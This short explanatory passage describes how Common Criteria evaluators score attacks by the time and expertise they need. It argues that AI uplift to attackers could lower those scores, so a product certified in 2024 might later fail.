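AI could affect these certificates even if nobody changes the rules. Common Criteria evaluators try to attack the product and score how difficult each attack would be, based partly on how long it takes and how much expertise it needs. If an AI model lets a moderately skilled person do in one day what used to take an expert two months, the same attack gets a much lower score. A product that passed in 2024 might then fail unless its maker had found and fixed the flaw first.
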